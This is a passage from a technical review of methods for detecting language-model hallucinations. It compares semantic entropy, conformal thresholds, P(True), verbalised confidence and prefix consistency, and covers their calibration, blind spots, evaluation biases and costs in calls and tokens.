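| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Semantic entropy was no better than perplexity on code and clearly worse on the other four tasks, although it needed five extra answers. The question-answering average combines eight question sets, some of which are multiple-choice or ask about a supplied passage. Semantic entropy probably works less well on these than on questions answered from memory. This test also used half as many samples as the original. Even so, the advantage Farquhar and colleagues found does not seem to extend to most other uses of a model.

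The way researchers decide which answers are wrong can also change the ranking. Many earlier tests counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that many checks did much worse when a language model judged correctness instead, a method that agreed better with human judgement. Perplexity's AUROC dropped by up to 45.9%. Semantic entropy's results changed much less than those of the other checks, so its good results in the original test are unlikely to be due to word matching. Farquhar and colleagues had also used GPT-4 as the judge in that test.

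None of these tests used a leading commercial model from 2026. The count-based version would work with such models, but it is unclear how many of the errors they still make are confabulations.

### Turning a score into a decision

A system needs a threshold to decide whether a score of 0.80 nats is high enough to withhold an answer. People often choose the threshold that works best on questions with known answers, but it may not suit other questions. Cherif chose thresholds on TruthfulQA, where 93% of the answers were wrong, and applied them to school science questions, where only 2.5% were. Average F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.06. This comparison exaggerates the problem because F1 depends heavily on how common errors are. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.05 on the science questions and 0.96 on TruthfulQA, so the chosen thresholds were of little use even on TruthfulQA.

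Li, Magesh and Veeravalli instead set the threshold by the false-alarm rate, the share of correctly answered questions that the system flags. They calculate the uncertainty score for each question in a calibration set of about 1,000 that the model answers correctly. For each new question, the system counts how many calibration scores are at least as high as the new score. The conformal *p*-value is this count plus one, divided by the size of the calibration set plus one.

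Suppose the calibration set has 999 questions, and 49 of them have a semantic entropy of 0.80 nats or more. A new question with a score of 0.80 then has a *p*-value of (49 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.05, which means that about one correctly answered question in 20 would score this high or higher. The system flags the answer if its designers accept false alarms on 10% of correctly answered questions, but not if they accept only 1%.

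The same approach can combine several scores, such as semantic entropy, word overlap and the cluster measure described above. Each score has its own *p*-value, and the system flags the answer if any of them is low enough. More scores mean more chances of a false alarm, so the limits have to be stricter. With five scores and a target of 10%, the system flags the answer if the lowest *p*-value is below about 0.009, or the second lowest is below about 0.018, and so on, up to about 0.044 for the highest. The full method uses slightly stricter limits because the calibration set is finite.

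The table shows the share of hallucination-prone questions that each method detected with Llama 3.1 8B at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Test | Semantic entropy, likelihood-weighted | Semantic entropy, count-based | Combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 36.9% | 52.0% | 74.9% |
| CoQA | 37.1% | 58.2% | 74.2% |
| TriviaQA | 69.0% | 81.4% | 86.5% |

The count-based version did better than the likelihood-weighted one on all three tests, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had found little difference. Combining scores helped most where semantic entropy was weak, but it can make results worse if some of the scores are poor. With Qwen3-4B, the combination had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.82 for the cluster measure alone.

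The detection rates are probably higher than a user would see. On CoQA and TriviaQA, the researchers counted a question as correctly answered only if at least 18 of the model's 20 samples matched the reference answer, and on HaluEval they required at least 16. They counted all other questions as prone to hallucination, including those that the model got right 15 times out of 20. This definition favours any check that measures disagreement, because questions on which the samples disagree are likely to count as prone to hallucination.

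The limit on false alarms also depends on the calibration questions. If users ask harder or vaguer questions, correct answers may vary more than those in the calibration set, and the system will then flag more than 10% of them. Mixing TriviaQA and CoQA questions in the calibration set changed detection rates by less than two points, but both datasets consist of short factual questions.

Even when the limit holds, most flagged answers can be right if errors are rare, as when screening references. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, a check that catches 75% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 10% will flag about 38 wrong answers and 95 right ones.

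## Asking the model how sure it is

Measuring disagreement requires several answers to every question. A simpler method is to ask the model whether a single answer is right, or how confident it is in that answer. The extra question can take very little computation, but the replies are often poor guides to accuracy, and some models use a lot of computation even for this question.

### Two ways to ask

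*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested P(True) on models from the AI company Anthropic. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model assigns to "(A) True". The system reads this probability directly instead of sampling an option, so it needs to run the prompt only once.

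A longer version of the prompt also includes other sampled answers. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model must judge whether "James Monroe" is correct. The other names, which here include the right answer, give it something to compare Monroe with.

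Verbalised confidence is a confidence level that the model writes in its reply. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. This method works with any model that returns text, while P(True) needs token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not reveal. Without them, a system can still ask the true-or-false question several times and use the share of "True" replies, but this again requires repeated calls. Agrawal and colleagues did much the same when they asked whether a paper existed.

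### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model that rates ten answers at 80% should get about eight right. If a model gets only five right, it is probably overconfident, but ten answers are too few to be sure, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time.

Researchers therefore use many more answers and group them by confidence. For each group, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the size of each group:

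ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose a model rates 60 answers at 95% and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It rates another 40 at 70% and gets 28 right, which is exactly 70%. The ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12 percentage points.

Calibration is different from the ability to rate right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A model that is right 80% of the time and rates every answer at 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help find the errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. A model that rates all its right answers at 99% and all its wrong ones at 95% is badly overconfident about its errors, but its AUROC is 1, and a system could remove every error by withholding answers rated below 97%.

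A system that withholds its most doubtful answers needs only confidence scores that rank answers well, and some questions with known answers for choosing the threshold. But a person who sees a single answer marked "80%" needs that figure to be calibrated, because they have no other answers to compare it with.

### The 2022 experiments

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained them only to continue text, not to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing the listed answers seems to have been easier for the models than deciding whether any of them was right.

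The true-or-false format worked better. When the proposed answers came from existing tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Its own answers were harder for it to judge, probably because a model's mistakes tend to be answers it rates as likely. On trivia, arithmetic and other tasks, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities were unreliable. With a fixed prompt, almost all the arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, including wrong ones. Adding 20 examples from the same test improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of answers.

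Including five samples in the prompt clearly helped with short answers, but less with computer programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems. The entropy of 200 samples per question, a measure of how much they varied, became a worse guide to success on programming problems as models grew, because larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked. Asking the model about one program has an advantage over measuring variation here, because the program isn't marked down when other samples differ from it.

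Larger models were generally better calibrated and better at judging their own answers. Keeping only answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy, and the gain was greater for larger models, even though models of every size were worse at judging answers from large models than from small ones. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that the ability to verify answers was improving faster than the ability to produce them.

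That conclusion rests on four related models, and the researchers warned that further training could disturb calibration. Commercial assistants usually go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained this way was badly overconfident. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. With two options, that setting turns a probability of 95% into 76% and one of 60% into 54%. The adjustment keeps the probabilities in the same order, so it can repair calibration without making the model better at identifying its errors.

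Even with extra samples and examples in the prompt, P(True) did less well than semantic entropy in the large test by Farquhar and colleagues.

### Stated confidence in reasoning models

If larger models judge themselves better, models that reason at length might do better still. Mei and colleagues tested this by measuring the verbalised confidence of four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four are now well behind the leading models, so the results may not apply to current ones.

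The models often stated a confidence above 85% when their answers were wrong. On two older tests, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, this did little harm to calibration because every model got more than 90% of the answers right. On SimpleQA, where every model scored below 40%, calibration was much worse. SimpleQA exaggerates the problem somewhat because it includes only questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly at least once.

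The models' stated confidence seems to have changed little with the difficulty of the test. If a model rated every answer at 95%, its calibration error would be 3 points on a test where it scored 92% and 60 points on one where it scored 35%. As long as its accuracy stayed below 95%, the error would fall by one point for each extra point of accuracy, so the two would have a correlation of −1. Mei and colleagues found a correlation of about −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, which was the best calibrated overall. Each figure comes from only five tests, but the pattern suggests that stated confidence that looks accurate on an easy test may be much too high on a hard one.

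Changing the prompt made little difference on average. The researchers tried asking the models to work step by step, to rate each step, and to give five guesses with a confidence for each. Asking for five guesses improved calibration for three of the models but made Claude less accurate and less well calibrated.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects on calibration. The researchers could control reasoning length only for Claude and o3-mini, which they tested at three levels. On GPQA, going from the lowest level to the highest raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but the calibration error rose much more. Calibration improved on average across all five tests, so the paper's claim that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident is too broad.

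On questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning, longer reasoning raised the calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Since none of these answers were right, the calibration error equals the average confidence, so the extra reasoning made the models more confident in answers that were still wrong.

### Asking the model to re-examine its reasoning

Mei and colleagues also tried a second round of questioning, in which they gave a model the question, the earlier reasoning and the earlier answer in a new session. The model gave a new confidence level without changing the answer. In one prompt, they simply asked it to think about the reasoning. In two stricter prompts, they told it to identify flaws, and in the strictest they also left out the earlier confidence level.

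In one example, the model was asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year is 1969. When it reviewed the answer, it wrote that the answer relied on guesses from the artists' biographies and lowered its confidence to 20%.

On average, the neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse and the stricter prompts improved it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, while Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. On a chemistry question that both models got wrong, o3-mini lowered its confidence from 95% to 75% when asked to find flaws and give a new rating. Claude found no significant flaws in its answer and raised its confidence from 90% to 95%.

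The request to find flaws may have improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek by lowering their confidence in every answer, rather than by helping them learn which answers were wrong. Lower confidence would improve an overconfident model's calibration even if the ranking of its answers stayed the same. The results for StrategyQA, an easier test, are consistent with this, because the strictest prompt slightly worsened calibration there. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors but not AUROC, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

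### Comparing answers to the same problem

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, directly measured how well scores rank answers. They wanted to improve majority voting by giving reliable solutions more weight, so the scores had to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same problem. They calculated AUROC separately for each problem that had both right and wrong answers, then averaged the results. This is a harder test than pooling all the questions, where a score can do well just by being lower on difficult ones.

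The researchers tested five open reasoning models on one set of science problems and three mathematics competitions, usually with 128 solutions per problem. For verbalised confidence, they asked the model in a further call to rate its solution from 0 to 100. For P(True), they used a rating of 0 or 1 and took the probability of "1" relative to "0" as the score.

Their own method, prefix consistency, cuts off a solution after 75% of its tokens, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the answer is the same, without asking for a rating. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, right answers reappeared 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. The table shows the published results averaged over the four tests. The last column gives the share of requests for a 0–100 rating that produced no usable number.

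| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, prefix consistency | No usable number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 38% |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 46% |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 | under 1% |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.72 | under 1% |

Stated confidence was barely better than chance. P(True) did somewhat better for three of the models, and for Nemotron2-9B it beat prefix consistency, but for Ministral3-14B it was worse than chance on all four tests. The ratings were therefore little help in choosing between competing solutions. They might still be useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, since that task depends partly on telling hard questions from easy ones.

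Good calibration would not necessarily have helped. Iwase and colleagues cite a study of weighted voting by Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025) in which the best-calibrated type of confidence improved results the least, while P(True), which was only moderately calibrated, improved them the most.

Prefix consistency needs the model's full reasoning so that the software can cut it short and have the model continue. This limits where the method can be used, because many commercial services hide the reasoning or provide only a summary.

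### Why some models returned no number

Across all the tests, 27.31% of the requests for a 0–100 rating and 12.82% of the requests for a 0 or 1 produced no usable number. P(True) was missing only 0.01% of the time, because the software could read the probabilities of the two digits even when the written reply was unusable.

Many of the failures came from the format. The prompt ended with an opening bracket, and the model was supposed to write a number and close the bracket. Some replies began with "score) 70", so the program stopped reading at the closing bracket and missed the number. Other replies contained no number at all. Mei and colleagues asked for the answer and the confidence together and had far fewer failures. Each of their models completed more than 97% of the questions. A more flexible program would probably recover many of the missing ratings, but the ratings the original program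 could read were poor at ranking solutions.

The missing ratings also affect the comparison of token use. Iwase and colleagues counted the tokens in each reply only up to the point where their program found a 0–100 rating. If it found none, they counted no tokens for that call, although the model had still produced a reply. Asking for confidence therefore used more tokens than they counted.

### When one extra question is cheap

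P(True) can take as little as one extra call. The model reads the question and one proposed answer, and the software takes the score from the first token of the reply. For a 20-token answer, that token adds 5% to the output. Earlier software for collecting such ratings from models without built-in reasoning limited the reply to one token.

Reasoning models often write other text before giving their rating. But Nemotron2-9B usually gave its rating and stopped, and its successful 0–100 replies had a median length of 5 tokens. For the models that often failed to give a usable number, the median was between 30 and 200 tokens. Iwase and colleagues had to allow as many tokens for the rating as for the original solution, because a strict limit could have cut off the reply before the rating appeared.

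A 200-token check is ten times as long as a 20-token answer, but it adds only 2% to the output for a 10,000-token solution, although the model also has to process that solution as input. The second round in Mei and colleagues' experiment takes more compute because the model has to work through the earlier reasoning and write a new assessment.

Including other samples in the prompt also adds calls. If the prompt for P(True) includes five answers, the system needs five calls to write them and a sixth to judge one, compared with two calls when it uses only one answer. If the system has already drawn those samples for a vote, it needs only the judging call, but the rating then adds to the work of repeated sampling instead of reducing it.

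Asking for the answer and a confidence level in the same reply avoids a second call. This adds only a few tokens if the model states its confidence without further reasoning, but the model then rates its answer with that answer and any reasoning behind it still in its context.

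## Errors that repeat, and other cases the checks miss

Comparing samples and asking for a confidence rating are both ways to look for signs of uncertainty. A model may show none if it has learned a false statement as firmly as a true one.

### The ceiling on what disagreement can catch

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. When asked again, it changes its answer on 12 of these but gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 8. A check that relies on disagreement can find at most the 12, so its recall cannot exceed 12 out of 20, or 60%. The check could also flag unanimous answers, but it would then flag every right answer on which the samples agree.

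If the check finds all 12 and raises no false alarms, 88 answers remain, of which 80 are right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 91%. The AUROC also has a ceiling. If the samples agree on all 80 right answers, those answers tie with the 8 consistent errors at zero entropy. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 4)/20, or 0.80, even though the check has found every error it could.

More samples can't raise this ceiling, but they help with errors that nearly always repeat. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten, 10 samples will all contain it about 35% of the time, and 20 samples about 12%.

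### When verification questions repeat the mistake

Factored verification can't catch such errors just by hiding the draft. If a model has firmly learned the false claim that sotorasib targets G12D, it will give G12D in both the draft and the separate answer, and the system will treat the error as confirmed. A reader may then trust it more than an unchecked answer.

A question can still expose a repeated error if it draws on different knowledge, as the one about Hillary Clinton's birthplace did. Asking which drugs target G12C might bring up sotorasib and reveal the conflict. But the model can't predict which question will do this, and retrieved documents are a more dependable source of independent evidence.

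### How often errors repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted repeated errors on trivia and science questions. They compared each model's most likely answer with 15 samples drawn at temperature 0.5, and called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing as that answer. The test is strict, but some errors that meet it would still vary with more samples or a higher temperature. For example, an answer that the model gives 95% of the time has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples.

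The researchers did this for nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. The share of errors that disagreement can't reveal therefore grew with model size.

They then tested several checks on each kind of error. The table shows AUROCs averaged over two sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Here it was trained on questions from the same set it was tested on.

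| Check | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy could not have caught the consistent errors, because the researchers chose errors on which the samples agreed. Its score fell below 0.5 because some right answers varied across samples and so looked more suspect than the wrong ones. The other rows are more informative, since those checks don't compare samples. All of them did worse on consistent errors, but P(True) and the probe were still clearly better than chance.

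Asking a second model may be more useful than asking the first one more questions. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence to a question it usually gets right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly and how certain it is of its wrong answer.

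To test knowledge, they asked each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. They counted the answer as known if all six replies were right and unknown if none were. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about two-thirds of the answers in TriviaQA counted as known, and about a third in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Fewer than 6% of the questions got a mix of right and wrong replies.

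The researchers then asked the known questions again, but put ordinary text before them, such as an instruction to be accurate or a student's request for help. Between 4% and 14% of the answers became wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. The added text may not be the only cause, because these prompts also contained one worked example instead of three.

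Simhi and colleagues checked their sorting of errors by shifting the models' internal activations in a direction associated with right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors about known facts, but 5% to 7% of the errors about unknown ones. The gap suggests that the two kinds of error do differ, although most errors of both kinds remained.

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors about known facts fell on the confident side of the threshold. For Mistral 7B, the figures using semantic entropy were 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions.

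The 9% to 43% range covers only errors about known facts, which are a small part of all errors. Mistral knew 31% of the answers in Natural Questions, got about 9% of those wrong after the added text, and was confident in 20% of these errors. These confident errors make up roughly 0.6% of all the questions. Mistral never answered 64% of the questions correctly, and it was probably confident in some of those wrong answers too, but the range excludes them.

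Simhi and colleagues also tested ways of withholding doubtful answers. One method counted the different answers among the samples, and another measured how improbable the samples were on average. Both worked well on hallucinations overall but much less well on the confident errors. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had selected those errors for their low uncertainty. Prompting the model to reflect did worst, and probes did best.

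Verification questions might work better than sampling on these errors, because the model can produce the right answer when the prompt changes. *HACK* does not test this.

### Models that vary too little

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text-continuing model into an assistant, may make a model more confident in its hallucinations. *HACK* reports that about 20% of Mistral 7B's hallucinations began with a token that the model gave a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% began with a token given a probability of at least 0.9.

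Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave ten word-for-word identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. The share for which all ten responses had the same meaning must be at least as high. The figure covers only the tuned model, so it does not show how much of the uniformity came from tuning.

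Their remedy is further training that encourages varied answers. In one version, the model learns from several differently worded correct answers to each question. In the other, it learns to prefer a list of varied answers to a list of near-copies. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Further training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
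| None | 0.703 | 0.720 | 0.713 |
| Ordinary, one answer per question | 0.719 | 0.747 | 0.743 |
| Several wordings per question | 0.726 | 0.756 | 0.764 |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.753 |
| Both kinds of varied training | 0.739 | 0.770 | 0.775 |

Both kinds together raised the average AUROC across the three models from 0.712 to 0.761. Ordinary training reached 0.736, so about half of the gain did not depend on variety. Every answer in the training data was correct, and the models learned only to vary the wording. Li and colleagues report that meanings diverged mainly when the model was hallucinating, which semantic entropy relies on. Only people who can train the model can use this remedy. A retrained model also makes somewhat different errors, so the rows do not compare exactly the same mistakes.

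### The case that most errors vary

Farquhar and colleagues defend semantic entropy by arguing that confabulations are a large part of all errors. They inferred this from semantic entropy outperforming a probe. The results of Tan and colleagues weaken that inference. Their probe did slightly better than semantic entropy even on errors that varied, so semantic entropy may have done better in the earlier comparison because the probe was weak rather than because of the mixture of errors.

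Other evidence supports the conclusion for small models. Llama's hallucinations were identical across ten responses in 12% of cases, so the other 88% varied at least in wording. Measured by semantic entropy, 80% to 89% of Mistral's errors about known facts counted as uncertain.

The AUROCs also give a rough estimate of the share of errors that vary. When a test mixes two kinds of error, its AUROC is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind. Semantic entropy scored 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on consistent ones in Tan and colleagues' tests, and 0.79 overall in the original test. If the first two scores also applied in the original test, a little under 80% of its errors would have varied. This is only a guide, because the two studies used different models and temperatures.

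The share probably falls as models improve, given what Tan and colleagues found about size. But their models date from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 may make a quite different mix of errors.

### False alarms on right answers

Disagreement can also make right answers look wrong. Suppose someone asks a model to name a moon of Jupiter, and ten samples give Europa four times, Io three times, Ganymede twice and Callisto once. All ten are right, but the semantic entropy is 1.28 nats, well above the 0.80 for the sotorasib example, which contained three wrong answers. Treating high semantic entropy as a sign of error assumes that only one of the differing answers can be right, which is false when a question has several right answers.

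Answers that differ in detail cause the same problem, as with "1998" and "1 October 1998" in the BSkyB example. Farquhar and colleagues point out that putting a year and an exact date in separate groups would be right in some contexts, so no single grouping rule suits every question.

The looser rule used for biographies avoids this false alarm but can miss real contradictions. Suppose the first sample is "1998" and the software compares later samples only with that one. "1 October 1998" and "2 October 1998" both entail "1998", so they would join the same group even though they contradict each other.

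Right answers can also look uncertain when neither problem applies. In *HACK*, many right answers fell on the uncertain side of the threshold, even though the model had answered the same questions correctly six times out of six.

### Languages with little training data

Models make many more errors in languages that are scarce in their training data. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues tested whether the checks also weaken in these languages (*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, 2026). They translated factual questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

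The table shows average results for questions about capitals, mostly of counties and other small places. The classifier takes the model's activations as input and was trained on examples in the same language as the test. The last column is calculated from published ratios, which give the size of the difference but not its direction, though it is most likely a fall.

| Language | Right answers | AUROC, classifier | Semantic entropy, difference from English AUROC |
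|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.79 | – |
| German | 64% | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.12 |

The checks weakened, but much less than the models' accuracy did. On questions about official languages, semantic entropy's AUROC differed from the English result by only one or two points. The two declines were closer on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, where average accuracy fell from 61% in English to 42% in Bengali and the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.66.

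A check whose AUROC is stable across languages can still protect some users less than others. Suppose it flags 75% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones in every language. With the accuracies in the table, about 91% of the unflagged English answers would be right, but only 51% of the unflagged Urdu ones.

When the classifier was trained only on English, it lost most of its value in other languages. A version that takes its input from a different part of the model had an average AUROC of 0.70 on the Urdu capitals after training on Urdu, but 0.52 after training on English. Training on all five languages together raised it to 0.67.

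### How scoring can flatter a check

Many researchers have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, to decide which answers are wrong. It finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in the same order but with gaps allowed, then combines precision and recall into an F1 score. Researchers commonly mark answers that score below 0.3 as wrong.

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One of the six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. The F1 score is 2/7, or about 0.29, and the rule marks a correct answer as wrong because it is a full sentence.

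For *The Illusion of Progress*, three people labelled 200 answers by Mistral 7B. ROUGE-L's agreement with their labels was 0.14 and a model judge's was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a more typical sample.

The choice also changed which check looked best. The table gives average AUROCs over three sets of questions. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal activations vary between samples.

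| Check | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore scored higher than semantic entropy under ROUGE-L but lower under the judge. Perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one set of questions. The 45.9% drop is that difference divided by the lower score, and relative to the starting score the drop is 31%.

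Answer length explains much of the distortion. EigenScore rose steeply with length, and ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong, so the two agreed for a reason unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, without changing any facts, raised AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 in one measurement.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Random mistakes by the scoring method move every check's AUROC towards 0.5 without giving any check an unfair advantage. But if the mistakes are related to a check's own scores, its AUROC is biased.

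An extreme example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, and a check that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the scoring method wrongly marks all 40 long right answers as wrong. It then counts 60 answers as wrong, 50 of which are long, and 40 as right, all of them short. Measured against these labels, the useless check has an AUROC of 55/60, or about 0.92.

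The two papers disagree about how well length predicts whether an answer is correct when a model judges correctness. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of several samples had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last among the checks they tested. They measured the length of a single answer, which may explain part of the difference, because in *The Illusion of Progress* a single answer's length did worse than the average for both models.

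Marking an answer correct whenever it contains the reference answer avoids penalizing long answers but introduces other mistakes. Datta and colleagues used this rule, and it accepted a response that named Hancock as the seat of Houghton County, Michigan. The right answer is Houghton, which appeared in the response only as part of the county's name. In the other languages, the rule more often rejected right answers because of spelling differences.

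Santilli and colleagues recommend a model judge, which agreed most closely with human labels on 450 answers. But if the judge is also part of the check, its mistakes could make that check look better than it is. They therefore advise comparing any judge with human labels before using it on a new task. Tan and colleagues did so for their own judge and found one disagreement in 300 answers.

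## What a check costs in calls, tokens and waiting time

A check that misses some errors can still be worth running if it doesn't add too much computation or waiting time. How much it adds depends on how many calls it makes, how much text each call contains and which calls have to wait for others.

### Counting the calls

Every variant of Chain-of-Verification uses one call to write the draft and one to revise it. The joint variant adds one call, for a total of three, and the two-step variant adds two, for a total of four. The factored variant adds one call to plan its *Q* questions and one to answer each of them, for a total of 3 + *Q*. Factor+revise also adds a comparison call for each question, for a total of 3 + 2*Q*.

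Long drafts can require more calls. For the biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues split each draft into passages, such as sentences, because the full planning prompt was too long for Llama 65B. The model planned questions for one passage at a time, so each passage after the first added a planning call.

| Variant | Calls | With 12 questions | With 12 questions and 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 3 | 3 | 10 |
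| Two-step | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Factored | 3 + *Q* | 15 | 22 |
| Factor+revise | 3 + 2*Q* | 27 | 34 |

The 34 calls are one to draft, eight to plan, twelve to answer, twelve to compare and one to revise. In the factored variant, the model also revised the biographies passage by passage, which could add seven calls to the 22. Current models accept much longer prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a limit of 1,050,000 tokens, so a system using that model could plan the questions for a whole biography in one call.

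To measure semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples for each question, which adds ten calls. Grouping the samples adds two entailment judgments each time the software compares a new sample with an existing group.

If all ten samples mean the same thing, each of the nine after the first needs one comparison, which makes 9 × 2 = 18 judgments. If all ten differ, the second sample needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on up to nine for the tenth, which makes 45 comparisons, or 90 judgments. The sotorasib samples, which split seven, two and one, would take between 22 and 46 judgments, depending on their order. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make these judgments, so each one required another model call, with only a one-word reply.

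The version for long texts generates several answers to each of several questions about every claim. The original test used 21 biographies containing 150 claims, with six questions per claim and three answers per question, which came to 2,700 short answers. Splitting the biographies into claims took another 21 calls, and writing the questions took 300. Each question also had four answers to group, counting the original claim. Grouping them takes 6 to 12 judgments per question, or 5,400 to 10,800 for all 900 questions, and the researchers used a small entailment model for this step.

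### From calls to tokens

Providers usually charge by the token, not by the call. OpenAI charges separate rates for input, cached input and output tokens. Two checks with the same number of calls can therefore have very different prices.

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so every call must include all the text the model needs. In factored verification, each answering call repeats the instructions and worked examples before its one question. The revision call contains the draft and every question and answer. In the long-text version of semantic entropy, the prompts for each claim also include all the text before that claim. A biography ten times as long would need ten times as many calls, but together they would resend more than a hundred times as much earlier text.

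Reasoning models also work through the problem again in each call, and providers bill that reasoning as output. OpenAI says raising the reasoning effort does not change a model's price per token but can change how many tokens it uses.

Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 writes a 400-token biography and checks it with factor+revise, using twelve questions and eight passages. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed this model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The token counts in the table are assumptions for short prompts with a few worked examples and no reasoning.

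| Stage | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1 | 50 | 400 | 0.82 |
| Plan | 8 | 4,800 | 480 | 2.88 |
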